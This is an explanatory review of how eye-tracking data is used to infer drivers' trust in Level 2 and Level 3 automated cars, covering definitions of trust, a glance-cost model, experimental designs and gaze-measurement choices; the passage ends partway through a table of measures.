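# Eye tracking as a measure of trust in driving automation and decision aids

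## Why looking might reveal trust

Eye tracking records where a person looks and for how long. Researchers who study automation use it to estimate trust, because they expect people who trust a machine to check on it less. Most of this work concerns cars that drive themselves for part of a journey, and some concerns alarms, detection software and AI advice. A 2025 review by Lee and Gutzwiller found the expected relation between trust and checking in only about half of 22 articles.

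Two drivers, Ines and Paul, are each watching a film on a tablet while travelling the same motorway in the same model of self-driving car. Ines watches hers for a minute or more at a stretch, while Paul looks up at the road every few seconds. Ines may trust the car more, as most observers would say, but Paul may also be looking up because he finds his film dull, feels carsick, or wants to know how far away his exit is.

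### Trust, reliance and monitoring

Most of this research takes its definition of trust from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004). The paper defines trust as the attitude that an agent, either a machine or another person, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. A driver who knew for certain that the car could not fail would therefore not need to trust it.

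Researchers had defined trust variously as an expectation, a willingness to act, or a state of being at risk. Lee and See distinguish these using a framework from social psychology in which beliefs inform attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour as far as circumstances allow. They class trust as an attitude and reliance, which means leaving the task to the system or following its advice, as a behaviour. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not use it, either because there is no time to switch it on or because doing so seems more trouble than it is worth. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect reliance.

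Ines and Paul rely on the car equally, since both let it drive, but they differ in monitoring, which means looking at the road, the displays or the raw data to check what the system is doing. Gaze is appealing partly because it can still vary between people, and from minute to minute, when everyone has left the driving to the car. But monitoring, like reliance, is a behaviour, and any factor that can keep reliance from reflecting trust can also keep monitoring from reflecting it.

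Hoff and Bashir divided trust into three layers in 2015, and *Trust in automated vehicles* (2023), a perspective article on how to define and measure trust in cars, applies them to driving. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation before encountering any particular system, and it varies with age, culture and personality. Situational trust applies to a particular moment, such as overtaking in rain. Learned trust builds up from what a person has heard about a system and then from using it. The article illustrates learned trust with an on-road study in which 15 first-time users of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, drove the same route ten times over two months. Their trust ratings rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth.

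*Trust in automated vehicles* also criticises the scheme, because researchers often blur situational and learned trust or use the terms interchangeably. The distinction matters to anyone who infers trust from eye movements. Comparing Ines with Paul mixes their dispositions with their reactions to this car on this road. Recording Paul alone, from his first drive to his tenth, holds his disposition roughly constant and is more likely to show what he has learned.

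### Automation levels and eye movements

SAE International, an engineering body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, of which Levels 2 and 3 matter most here. At Level 2 (partial automation), the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3 (conditional automation), the car drives itself within limits, for instance on certain motorways. A driver such as Ines may then look away to watch a film, but must take over when prompted.

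The meaning of a glance at the road depends on the level of automation. A Level 2 driver who watches the road may distrust the car or may just be following the rules. A Level 3 driver is free to ignore the road, so looking up at it is more of a choice. Most of the reasoning below fits Level 3 best.

The eye sees fine detail only in a small central patch of the visual field, about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length, so it has to jump from spot to spot to take in a scene. Between jumps, the gaze rests on one spot, usually for at least 100 milliseconds. This is called a fixation. Analysts divide the scene into areas of interest, such as the windscreen or the tablet, and assign each stretch of gaze to one of them. A glance is an unbroken period of looking at one area and contains one or more fixations. If Paul looks up from the film at a lorry, then at a road sign, then at the lorry again,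 and returns to the film, he has made three fixations but only one glance at the windscreen.

### From trust to fewer looks

The argument from trust to gaze runs through a judgement about whether a look is worth making, and a rough formula makes the steps visible. Suppose a driver expects failures at a rate of λ per minute. After t minutes without a look, the chance that something has gone wrong is then about λt. Let q be the chance that a look would let the driver put things right in time, L the harm this would avoid, and c the cost of the look, here a missed piece of the film. A look becomes worthwhile once λtqL exceeds c, that is, about once every c/(λqL) minutes. The monitoring frequency, or number of checking glances per minute, is therefore

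λqL / c

Trust affects λ, the rate at which the driver expects failures. A driver who trusts the car expects fewer failures, so each look is worth less and the driver looks less often. If Ines looks up once a minute and Paul twelve times, and they are otherwise alike, Paul expects failures twelve times as often as Ines does. If Ines also finds her film four times as hard to look away from, the difference in what they expect shrinks to a factor of three. The formula shows how much else must be equal before we can infer a difference in trust from a difference in looking. It doesn't assume that drivers do this calculation.

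Representing trust by λ assumes that trust is only an expectation about failure. Lee and See treat trust as partly a feeling, and a driver can feel at ease in a car without any belief about how often it errs. At Level 3, a driver may also trust the car in one respect but not another. They may expect it to often meet situations it cannot handle, yet trust it to request a takeover in time, and so watch the film without worrying.

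A lower λ makes a look less valuable if the driver looks to catch failures and believes that catching one would help. A driver who doubts their own ability to recover the car has a small q, gains little from looking, and may look less without trusting the system more. Someone new to the system may look up often out of curiosity about how it behaves.

The formula also assumes that drivers give something up by watching the road, and that they adjust how much they look according to how much they give up. With no film or phone to turn to, c is close to zero, and drivers may watch the road however much they trust the car. Research on complacency, the usual term for checking automation too little, is consistent with this. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with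 the automated one for the operator's attention. Habit and workload can also change how often drivers look, even when their trust stays the same.

Finally, the argument depends on gaze being a sign of attention, but an eye tracker records only where the eyes point. Paul can stare at the road while thinking about the plot of the film. Ines can notice brake lights at the edge of her vision, or feel the car slow down, without looking up from the tablet.

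Researchers have to infer trust from looking, which is harder than predicting looking from trust. Even if trust always reduced looking, a driver who seldom looks might do so for any of the other reasons. Looking also affects trust. *Trust in automated vehicles* notes that side tasks may hinder drivers from adjusting their trust, because distracted drivers don't see how the system behaves. A driver who trusts the car early and looks away will miss small errors that might have made them warier, so looking less helps keep their trust high. A correlation between looking and trust therefore cannot show which came first.

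### Where the idea came from

Researchers studied trust and monitoring in factories before they studied them in cars. *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reports two experiments in which people supervised a simulated milk pasteurisation plant and could run its pumps automatically or by hand. The more the operators trusted the automation, the less they monitored it. They used automation they trusted and preferred manual control when they distrusted it. Their trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed, and any sign of incompetence lowered their trust, even a fault that didn't affect the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function of a pump spread to another function of the same pump but not to separate equipment.

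That inverse relation led to the later eye-tracking work, though it comes from a small literature with a mixed record. In *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, Lee (2020) rebuilt the pasteuriser and repeated the experiment with 12 male students to test an account in which trust rests first on faith in the machine, then on its dependability and finally on its predictability. Dependability was the best predictor of trust throughout, which contradicts the 1996 results. FORRT's page on *Trust in automation. Part II*, part of an online atlas of replications, accordingly lists a 2021 article by Lee and colleagues as a failed replication. Lee's conclusions concern how trust develops, not how often operators checked the pumps, so they neither strengthen nor weaken the finding about monitoring.

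*Are you in the loop?* (Louw and Merat, 2016) says that automation turns the driver from an active operator into a passive supervisor, which is the job Muir and Moray's participants had with pasteurisers. In the same year, Hergeth and colleagues studied trust and monitoring in a driving simulator.

### When rarely looking is the best policy

Saying that Ines trusts the car too much is a further claim. Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do, and "overtrust" for trust that exceeds what it can do. They mention the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation malfunctioned, and ran aground because the crew did not step in. With cases like this in mind, researchers and accident investigators have often taken a missed failure as proof of complacency.

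Moray and Inagaki objected to this in 2000. Someone with several things to watch cannot watch them all at once, so it makes sense to look only rarely at one that almost never goes wrong. Even a person who divides their attention perfectly will then sometimes miss a failure, so neither a miss nor a low number of looks proves complacency. To judge whether someone was complacent, we need to know how often they should have looked, given how often the system fails and what else they had to do. Moray later called operators who look less than the optimum complacent, those who match it "eutectic", and those who look more sceptical. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on accident investigation, quotes Moray and Inagaki as writing that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator" when the real fault may lie in the design of the system.

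In the formula, λ is the failure rate that Ines expects, but the car also has a true failure rate. If both are very low, one look a minute may be enough. Her few looks could then still be a sign of high trust, but they would not show that she trusts the car too much.

Working out such a benchmark is laborious, as Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) found in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They started from their own eye-tracking experiment with a simple flight simulation, in which participants steered with a joystick, managed fuel tanks and watched four engine gauges. Automation corrected most gauge malfunctions, and participants had ten seconds to notice any it missed. It corrected 87.5 per cent of malfunctions for one group and 56.25 per cent for another, and for a third it switched between the two rates every ten minutes. The 87.5 per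 cent group looked at the gauges least and missed the most failures, which would usually be read as complacency.

To test that interpretation, Bagheri and Jamieson gave each of the three tasks a penalty that fell from 1, for a person who never looks at it, to 0, for a person who looks as often as possible. They estimated the curves in between by having people look at one task at a time to the beat of a metronome. They then added the three penalties, allowed one look per second in total, and searched for the division of looks that gave the lowest sum. The best strategy was the same whether or not the automation was reliable. Compared with that strategy, the group with reliable automation divided its looks less efficiently than the others, but it became more efficient as the session went on. Complacency should make checking worse as people grow used to a machine that seldom fails, so Bagheri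 and Jamieson concluded that complacency did not explain the poor performance.

Their benchmark also has a weakness. It scores monitoring by the percentage of failures missed, so missing every failure carries the same penalty whether there are many or few. This leaves out the rarity of failures, on which much of Moray and Inagaki's argument depends, and probably helps to explain why reliability made no difference to the best strategy. If each missed failure had carried a penalty instead, the best strategy would have been to look at the reliable automation less often. The best strategy therefore depends on how serious the analyst judges a miss to be, which is harder to decide for a car at motorway speed than for a gauge in a simulation.

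### Why researchers do not simply ask

Inferring trust from gaze requires many assumptions, and most studies use a questionnaire, but questionnaires have limits that have led researchers to consider gaze. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) explain in *Measurement of Trust in Automation* that trust is a latent variable, so every method has to infer it from something observable. A rating scale reduces trust to a single value and depends on how well people can judge their own state of mind. Occasional ratings can also miss changes in trust during use. Walker, Wang and colleagues, in *Gaze behaviour and electrodermal activity*, give the same reason for using gaze in automated cars, and add that questionnaires are hard to use in applied settings.

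Asking Ines to rate her trust more often, during the drive, makes her stop watching the film and think about the car, and the question may well send her eyes to the road. If the researcher waits until the end, Ines has to sum up the whole journey in one number. Suppose the car brakes hard for no visible reason ten minutes in and then drives faultlessly for the rest of the hour. Lee's experiments suggest that trust falls after such a fault and recovers with error-free use, so a rating at the end might not reflect the episode at all. The eye tracker in Bagheri and Jamieson's laboratory took 30 readings a second. A similar device in the car would capture both the fall and the recovery without anyone having to question Ines, provided that they affected where she looked.

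## Designing a situation in which gaze can show trust

The eye tracker in Ines's car can detect a change in her trust only if the drive gives her a reason to move her eyes when her trust changes. In the formula λqL / c, trust affects λ, the failure rate a driver expects. A researcher therefore wants λ to vary between drivers, or within one driver over time, while the chance that a look helps (q), the harm at stake (L) and what the driver gives up by looking (c) stay the same. No study fully achieves this, but some come much closer than others.

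### What the drive must provide

Drivers need something other than the road that is worth looking at, or c will be close to zero for all of them. Manchon, Bueno and Navarro (2022), in *How the initial level of trust in automated driving impacts drivers' behaviour*, let 40 people do as they liked during a 30-minute motorway drive in a simulated car that needed no help from them. The drivers spent about a third of the time on their phones, 17 per cent on a tablet, 14 per cent reading, and 22 per cent only watching the driving environment. Free choice is realistic, but it lets c vary from person to person, and some activities, such as listening to the radio, don't require looking away from the road. Two drivers took up no activity, and their gaze would make them look equally wary, although one had come to the study trusting automated cars and the other distrusting them.

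Drivers must also be free to look away. If the experimenter tells them to watch the road, differences in gaze will partly reflect how closely they follow that instruction. They should also be able to take control. Manchon and colleagues disabled manual control so that every participant met the same events. A driver who realised this had a q of zero and, according to the formula, no reason to look up. Drivers still spent much of the journey watching the road, perhaps because they wanted reassurance or were used to looking ahead. Such looks are easier to interpret when drivers can take control, although those who intervene will then have a different journey from those who don't.

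Drivers should have to look in different places to check the automation and to do the side task. In the same simulator, a strip along the edge of the tablet showed whether the automation was on, and games and web pages filled the rest of the screen. The researchers coded gaze from video of the drivers' faces, in steps of a tenth of a second, and counted looks at the strip as monitoring and looks at the rest of the tablet as side task. Two areas so close together are hard to tell apart on video, and each error wrongly counts monitoring as side task or the reverse. Putting the status display behind the steering wheel and the film low in the centre of the car makes these errors less likely. The distance also makes it harder for drivers to watch the road with their peripheral vision.

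A study can show that gaze reflects trust only if its drivers differ in how much they trust the car. To get a wide range of trust, Manchon and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 90 people and invited the 20 most trustful and the 20 most distrustful. The distrustful group watched the road for 43.4 per cent of the time and the trustful group for 28.3 per cent. Leaving out everyone in the middle makes such a difference easier to find, but it also makes the relation between trust and gaze look stronger than it is among drivers in general. The groups also differed in other ways. For example, 14 of the 20 distrustful drivers were women, compared with 6 of the 20 trustful ones. To find out whether trust itself changes gaze, a researcher has to assign drivers to groups at random and then change one group's trust.

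Finally, the drive should include a failure, because a low number of looks may be sensible in a car that rarely errs. In a 2018 simulator experiment, researchers gave 40 people introductory information that either promoted or lowered their trust in a Level 3 car. During the 17-minute drive, the trust-promoted group looked less at the road and instruments and more at the side task. The drivers then had to take control to avoid a collision. The trust-promoted group did so 1.15 seconds later on average, and six of its members hit the obstacle, while nobody in the other group did. Without the obstacle, the researchers would have known only that one group looked less at the road and instruments.

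Looking less may not have caused the collisions, since a driver who trusts the car may see an obstacle and wait for the car to deal with it. In a set of test-track experiments, 76 drivers supervised a highly reliable car for 30 minutes, after which the vehicle in front moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Twenty-one of them crashed even though they were looking at the object. A failure event is therefore most useful when the researcher records both where drivers were looking when it began and what they did next.

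### Watching as a duty and watching as a choice

Suppose Paul looks at the road for 80 per cent of a journey. In a Level 3 car, he chose to look that much, and distrust is one plausible reason. In a Level 2 car, he must watch the road throughout, so he neglected that duty for a fifth of the journey.

Drivers at Level 2 are required to watch the road, so researchers can learn more from a driver who looks away than from one who watches it. But looking away may reflect a relaxed attitude to rules as much as trust in the car, so Level 2 is a poor setting for testing whether gaze measures trust. Level 2 is still important for safety, because a driver who trusts the car too much may miss something that only the driver can deal with.

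Petkac, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation*, show how easily a driver's assigned duty can affect a behavioural measure of trust. They analysed data from 25 drivers who each went through eight near-collisions in a simulator. The automation behaved identically for everyone, and only the instructions differed between the Level 2 and Level 3 groups. The researchers coded hand position rather than gaze, using a five-point scale from resting in the lap (1) to the top of the steering wheel (5). They did this at five moments around each collision alert and took higher hands to mean lower trust. The Level 2 group averaged 3.60 and the Level 3 group 2.45, but the two groups' ratings on trust questionnaires did not differ significantly. Petkac and colleagues concluded that behaviour may capture aspects of trust that questionnaires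 overlook.

A simpler explanation is that the drivers were following instructions. The experimenters told the Level 2 group to keep their hands on the wheel, their feet over the brakes and their attention on the road. They told the Level 3 group only to be ready to take over on request. A driver following the Level 2 instructions would hold the wheel whether or not they trusted the car. Petkac and colleagues acknowledge that compliance may account for part of the difference. Within the Level 3 group, drivers who held their hands higher also tended to report less distrust (a correlation of −0.65), although higher hands are supposed to indicate more distrust on the hand scale.

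The study also does not establish that the two groups trusted the car equally. The Level 3 group averaged 8.53 on one questionnaire and the Level 2 group 6.88, a gap in the same direction as the difference in hand behaviour, and a sample of 25 is too small to rule out a real difference. The instructions would also have confounded an analysis of looks at the road, because the Level 2 instructions covered those as well.

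Researchers can also change what drivers have to do. *The Effect of Motor Control Requirements on Drivers' Eye-Gaze Pattern* (Cirino Goncalves, Louw and Quaresma, 2020) compared eye movements in lane changes that drivers made by hand, made after taking control back from the car, or left to the car. Drivers who are steering have to look where the car is going, so the task affects where they look. A study of trust works better if it keeps every driver at the same level of automation and changes trust by other means.

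### Ways of shifting trust

The easiest way to vary trust is to give two groups different introductory information before the drive, so that both travel the same road in a car that behaves identically. In the 2018 experiment, this produced medium-sized differences in reported trust, and drivers who reported more trust spent less time looking at the road or instruments. However, drivers may also learn from the briefing where to look, or take it as a hint about what the experimenter wants.

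Another way is to change how well the car drives. Walker and colleagues did this by showing people cars that drove well or badly. *Calibration of Trust in Automated Driving* (2022) reports on 61 drivers, some initially trustful and some distrustful, who experienced automation with a smooth or an abrupt driving style. Drivers in such experiments can judge the car by its driving, much as they would on a real road. But bad driving also attracts attention directly, so even a passenger who trusts the car completely will look up if it brakes hard. When Eisma, Eijssen and de Winter had 20 people monitor videos of a simulated trip, they tended to look at the windscreen, mirrors or dashboard when something happened there.

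Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) included risk and failures in their study, *How Can I Trust You?*, and recorded both gaze and frequent trust ratings. Forty drivers wore eye-tracking glasses in a Level 3 simulator and could watch YouTube videos on a tablet. They made three drives of about 15 minutes along the same motorway and rated their current trust in the system aloud, from 1 to 7, eight times per drive.

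The first drive was sunny and uneventful. In the second, there was heavy rain, the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times, and drivers believed that half their pay depended on their performance. Average trust fell from 5.72 in the first drive to 3.77 in the second. The share of time drivers spent looking at the tablet rather than the driving task fell from 42 to 27 per cent, and the average number of times they took over rose from 1.3 to 3.3.

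The ratings and gaze changed as expected, but the second drive changed more than trust. Swerves raise λ, the failure rate a driver expects. Money at stake raises L, the harm a look might avoid, and can make drivers look up more even if they trust the car as before. Rain makes the road harder to see, so each look may have to last longer. All the drivers also did the low-risk drive first. Ebinger and colleagues argue that this order should have worked against their result, because trust usually grows with use. If drivers grew tired of the videos, however, that could have worked in favour of the result. The experiment shows that drivers adapt their gaze to a riskier drive, but not how much of this change came from lower trust.

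In the third drive the car failed twice, each time swerving strongly into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds. The failures came early in the drive for some participants and late for others. The timing made no detectable difference to trust, which fell by 31 per cent after an early failure and 35 per cent after a late one. In the early-failure group, trust began to recover within ten seconds of the end of the second failure and kept rising until the sixth of the eight ratings. Monitoring jumped when the car failed and then dropped back just as quickly. Gaze seems to have followed the swerve more closely than it followed trust. The evidence is thin because it comes from 19 drivers and gaze averaged over whole minutes, and Ebinger and colleagues leave open whether trust and monitoring recover differently. Still, a researcher who looks at gaze only in the minute after a failure risks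 measuring how startling the failure was rather than how much drivers trusted the car.

### Instructions that move gaze without moving trust

A 2026 experiment in the Japan Automobile Research Institute's simulator tested introductory briefings on Level 2 automation with 55 drivers who had never used such a system. Each driver heard one of three briefings, which lasted about five minutes. The basic briefing gave the minimum information found in a car's manual. The capability-focused briefing explained how the system controls the car and how its cameras detect other vehicles. The limitation-focused briefing emphasized rain, fog and the driver's duty to step in. The drivers then supervised 15 minutes of automated driving, which ended when the vehicle ahead braked too sharply for the automation to handle.

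Participants rated their trust from 0 to 100 four times, first before the briefing and last after the drive. Average trust rose from 59 to 68 in the basic group, from 51 to 64 in the capability group and from 52 to 72 in the limitation group. The increases did not differ significantly between groups, and the researchers concluded that trust grew mainly through experience of the car.

They analysed gaze over 24 seconds around a moment, nearly 12 minutes into the drive, when another car cut in. The capability group spent more time looking at the displays than either of the other groups, and its glances there lasted longer. All three groups looked at the centre of the road for almost the same time, between 11 and 12 seconds. In the emergency, the median reaction time was 2.1 seconds in the capability group, 2.8 in the limitation group and 2.7 in the basic group. Only the difference between the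 capability and limitation groups was statistically significant.

The capability group's gaze more likely reflects drivers making better sense of the displays because they understood the system than lower trust in the car, and the researchers also favour this explanation. Someone who had recorded only gaze might have concluded that these drivers were checking the car more because they trusted it less, but the ratings do not support that. In terms of the formula, the briefing made a look at the display more useful but did not change the expected failure rate.

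These findings are tentative because the capability group had only 15 members, the display measures were exploratory, and the scanning measures that the researchers had chosen in advance showed no difference between the groups. The study was also too small to rule out modest differences in how trust grew. Still, the possibility it illustrates affects how we read other experiments. In the 2018 study, introductory information changed both trust and gaze, and part of its effect on gaze may have come directly from what drivers had heard. Warnings that tell drivers to look back at the road can change gaze in the same direct way. A study that uses words to change trust therefore needs trust ratings to show that trust changed, and a script that gives both groups the same advice about where to look.

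### A design for a 30-minute drive

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether trust changes how often people check on a Level 3 car on a motorway. In the design below, the researcher changes people's trust by varying how the car drives, and measures gaze only when the car drives the same way for everyone.

Both groups read the same instructions, which explain that the car will drive and will ask for help when it reaches its limits, and that the driver may watch a film and may take over at any time. The instructions don't mention trust or suggest where to look. Before the main drive, drivers take a ten-minute practice drive in which the car asks them to take over once, so that they know they can regain control and q is not zero. Practice also reduces their curiosity about the new system. In the study by Manchon and colleagues, the number of glances at the driving environment fell mainly between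 the first and second ten minutes.

| Minutes | What happens | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0–8 | The car drives smoothly for everyone. The researcher uses gaze from minutes 4 to 8 as a baseline, then asks for a trust rating. | The baseline shows how often each person looks up out of habit. |
| 8–24 | For one group, the car swerves gently towards the lane marking at minutes 8, 12, 16 and 20. For the other, it keeps to its lane. | Repeating the swerves should stop trust from recovering fully. |
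| 10–12, 14–16, 18–20, 22–24 | The researcher analyses gaze from these periods only. | The last swerve is at least two minutes past, so it is no longer drawing the eyes. |
| 24 | Drivers rate their trust again. | The rating shows whether the swerves lowered trust, and comes after the last gaze period so that the question cannot disturb it. |
| 27 | The car drifts out of its lane over ten seconds, without a warning. | Drivers who are looking have a chance to correct it. |

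The failure comes last because it would change trust for the rest of the drive. It is silent because an alarm would make everyone look at the road at once, and the simulator should have a fixed base so that nobody can feel the drift. The drift's length affects how well it separates drivers who check the road often from those who rarely do. If Ines looks up once a minute and Paul every five seconds, Ines has about a one in six chance of seeing a ten-second drift, while Paul is sure to see it. Both would have time to notice a one-minute drift. Ines would almost always miss a two-second drift, and Paul would miss it more often than not.

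All drivers choose from the same few films, which play with subtitles and no sound so that drivers cannot follow the plot by ear while watching the road. Choosing the film makes them less likely to look up out of boredom. The film stops automatically when the driver takes the wheel; Ebinger and colleagues noticed that having to pause a video by hand complicated their participants' reactions. The film plays on a tablet low in the centre of the car, and the automation's status appears behind the steering wheel, not on the tablet.

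Every driver can lose the same small bonus if the car leaves its lane, so the drive has some stakes but L stays the same across groups. Afterwards, drivers say how much they enjoyed the film, whether they felt sick, and what they thought they were supposed to do. The last question checks whether they took in the briefings as intended. The 2026 experiment had no such check, so its researchers could not tell.

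The researcher sends out a trust questionnaire some days in advance, recruits people from the whole range of scores, and pairs those with similar scores. One member of each pair, chosen at random, gets the car that swerves. The sample has to be larger than is usual in this field. Each group needs about 64 drivers with usable gaze data to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. Some recordings will fail, and the main scanning measures in the 2026 experiment covered 47 of its 55 participants. At that rate, the researcher should recruit about 150 people.

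If drivers in the swerving car report less trust and also look up more in the quiet periods, lower trust is a good explanation for the extra looks. If they report less trust but look up no more than the other drivers, the ratings show a difference that gaze does not. If they look up more but rate their trust the same, the researcher should first suspect that the swerves changed something else, such as how comfortable it was to watch a film.

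## Turning eye recordings into measures

An eye tracker that takes 50 readings a second produces 90,000 gaze positions per driver in the 30-minute drive described above. The researcher has to reduce these to a few numbers, such as how often each driver looked up per minute. Choices such as whether to count mirrors as part of the road can change which of two drivers appears to monitor the car more.

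Two documents help with these choices. The international standard ISO 15007, *Road vehicles* (2020), defines glances and glance-based measures for studies of drivers. ISO reviewed it in 2026 and confirmed it as current. *Minimal reporting guideline for research involving eye tracking (2023 edition)* (Dunn, Alexander and colleagues, 2023) lists twelve things that every eye-tracking study should report, from the model of the tracker to the proportion of data lost.

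Holmqvist and colleagues have retracted their 2022 article on the foundations for such a guideline, so researchers should cite Dunn and colleagues' list instead. According to *Retraction Note* (Holmqvist, Örbom and colleagues, 2024), several statements in the article relied on two references that should not have been used. Dunn and colleagues describe earlier work by Holmqvist's group as the foundation of their own, but they chose the items on their list through anonymous suggestions and three rounds of voting, so the list does not depend directly on the two references.

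### Cameras, glasses and calibration

Cameras mounted in the car don't move relative to it, so software can translate the direction of a driver's gaze into a place on the windscreen or dashboard. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) used three cameras inside a simulator car and a fourth on its roof to track people supervising a Level 2 system. Drivers don't have to wear any equipment, but such cameras can lose track of their eyes when they turn their heads far to one side.

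Eye-tracking glasses move with the head, so looking straight ahead through them can mean looking at the road or, with the head bowed, at a tablet. Petersen, Robert and colleagues (2019), in *Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance*, stuck markers on each monitor and on the touchscreen so that they could tell which surface a driver was looking at. Wearing the glasses also reminds drivers that somebody is studying their eyes, which may make them watch the road more carefully than they otherwise would.

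Both kinds of tracker need calibration. The driver looks at several points in known positions, and the software uses the recordings to work out how the image of the eye corresponds to the direction of gaze. The driver then looks at further points so that the researcher can measure the remaining error. Dunn and colleagues ask researchers to report the targets, the error they would accept, and what would have made them recalibrate.

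How much an error matters depends on the size of the target. On a display 75 centimetres away, a one-degree error shifts the recorded gaze by 1.3 centimetres, and a three-degree error shifts it by almost four. With the larger error, a look at the automation's status symbol could be recorded as a look at the speedometer, but a look at the middle of the windscreen would rarely be recorded as a look at the tablet. A recording can therefore be accurate enough to show how often Paul looks up from his film, but not which symbol he reads.

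Errors can also grow during a drive. Suppose Paul's glasses slip so that his recorded gaze is three degrees too low. Some of his looks at the road just above the bonnet will count as looks at the instrument display. He will seem to be looking less at the road and more at the display, which an analyst might take for growing doubt about the automation. Nkusi and colleagues checked the calibration before and after every drive, which is a good way to catch such a shift.

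### Deciding what counts as monitoring

The analyst next draws the areas of interest. According to ISO, an area should be no smaller than the tracker can resolve, which is about half a degree for typical systems. In practice, small areas need a wider margin, because calibration errors are often larger than half a degree.

*The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (Cai, Demir and colleagues, 2026) began with ten areas, including four within the windscreen and four on a tablet that showed information about the automation. It then merged each set of four, which left the windscreen, tablet, speedometer and central mirror. Merging puts more data into each area and reduces the effect of small errors in measured gaze position, but the resulting measures can't distinguish a driver checking the lane from one looking at the landscape.

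The mirrors are harder to classify. Nkusi and colleagues counted the windscreen as the road and everything else as off-road. ISO also leaves the rear-view mirror out of the "road scene ahead", and tells researchers to state which areas they have counted. But a driver who doubts the car may well check the mirrors before it changes lane. Suppose that, in one minute, one driver looks at the road ahead for 12 seconds and the mirrors for 6, while another looks at the road ahead for 15 seconds and never at the mirrors. The second driver monitors more if only the road ahead counts (25 per cent of the time against 20), but the first monitors more if the mirrors count too (30 per cent against 25).

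Ahlström, Kircher and colleagues (2021) show in *Eye Tracking in Driver Attention Research* that analysts can classify the same look by its direction, its target or its purpose. In their example, a driver who means to go straight on at a junction glances right, and their gaze lands on a cyclist who is already riding away. An analyst could code this as a look to the right, a look at a cyclist, or a check for traffic from the right, which the driver had to make whether or not a cyclist was there. Similarly, a driver who looks over their shoulder for overtaking cars may fixate on the guardrail.

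Researchers studying trust need to know why a driver looked somewhere, because monitoring means looking to check what the system is doing. The eye tracker doesn't record the reason for a look, so a person has to judge it from the traffic and the driver's earlier looks. Coders who know which group was supposed to distrust the car may see more checking in that group, so they should work without knowing the group. A second coder should classify part of the data independently.

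Software that classifies gaze also needs checking. ISO describes checking 5 per cent of the data and using Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two classifications agree beyond chance. The correction for chance matters when drivers look at one thing most of the time. If Ines watches her film for 90 per cent of a journey, a faulty program that labels every reading "film" will be right 90 per cent of the time, but its kappa will be zero.

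### The shortest look that counts

When the eyes jump from the tablet to a mirror, they may cross the windscreen, and the tracker may record a reading or two there even though the driver was not looking at the road. ISO calls this a fly-through. Analysts remove fly-throughs by ignoring any stay in an area that lasts less than a set minimum. Nkusi and colleagues set the minimum at 100 milliseconds. ISO supports limits of both 100 and 120 milliseconds, because it states that fixations typically last from 100 milliseconds to two seconds but also classifies stays of up to 120 milliseconds as fly-throughs.

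A tracker that takes 50 readings a second, like the glasses Cai and colleagues used, takes one every 20 milliseconds, so the two limits differ by a single reading. The choice between them can still matter, and it affects counts of brief looks far more than shares of time. Suppose Paul checks the status display twelve times in a minute, and four of those checks last 110 milliseconds. A minimum of 100 milliseconds counts all twelve checks. Raising it to 120 leaves eight, but reduces his measured time on the display by less than half a second.

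The stricter limit can also lengthen other glances. If Ines looks up from her film for 110 milliseconds between two four-second looks at the tablet, the limit removes her look at the road. An analyst who then joins the two looks at the tablet will record one off-road glance of just over eight seconds.

Researchers also differ on when a glance begins. ISO counts from the moment the gaze starts moving towards an area, whereas Cai and colleagues added up only the fixations within it. If the eyes take a tenth of a second to reach the road, twelve one-second glances contain at most 10.8 seconds of fixation, and three four-second glances at most 11.7. Counting only fixations would therefore make a driver who looked up more often seem to have watched the road less than another with the same total glance time.

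### Gaps in the recording

Dunn and colleagues define data loss as the share of readings that are missing or that the analyst discards. A tracker that should deliver 250 readings a second but delivers only 225 reliable ones has lost 10 per cent. That figure doesn't show whether the loss will distort the result, because trackers often lose more data when people look in some directions than in others. For example, the eyelids can cover part of the pupil when a driver looks down at a tablet.

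Suppose Ines spends 12 seconds of a minute looking at the road and 48 watching her film, and the tracker loses a quarter of the readings from the film but none from the road. That leaves 48 seconds of valid data, 12 on the road and 36 on the film. Dividing her road time by the valid time gives 25 per cent instead of the correct 20. Dividing by the full minute gives the correct figure for the road but understates her time on the film. Researchers can't report data loss separately for each area, because they don't know where the driver was looking when readings were lost, but they can at least compare the loss between groups and between parts of the drive.

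Blinks cause short gaps in the recording, so a four-second look at the road that contains a blink will become two glances unless the analyst fills the gap. ISO describes normal blinks as lasting up to 300 milliseconds, so a sensible rule is to fill gaps up to that length if the gaze was in the same area before and after. Filling longer gaps reduces false counts but could hide a real look somewhere else.

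Some recordings fail altogether. Nkusi and colleagues lost five of 30 participants to technical problems in the first of their two experiments. ISO suggests asking people to wear contact lenses instead of glasses and to tie back long hair, and warns that make-up can interfere with tracking. If the tracker fails mostly for people with glasses, dropping those participants may leave a sample younger than the one recruited.

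Researchers should make all these choices before they see the results, and then repeat the analysis with reasonable alternatives, such as a minimum of 120 milliseconds or with mirrors counted as road. A difference between two groups that appears under only one set of choices is weak evidence about trust. The review *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content* recommends that researchers also report the algorithm that detected fixations, its thresholds and how they handled blinks, so that others can repeat the analysis.

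### How often and how long

The table defines nine measures. T is the length of the period analysed, which should include only time when the automation was on. A checking glance is a glance at any area the researcher has decided to count as monitoring.

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Monitoring frequency | number of checking glances / T in minutes |
| Monitoring ratio | total duration of checking glances / T × 100% |
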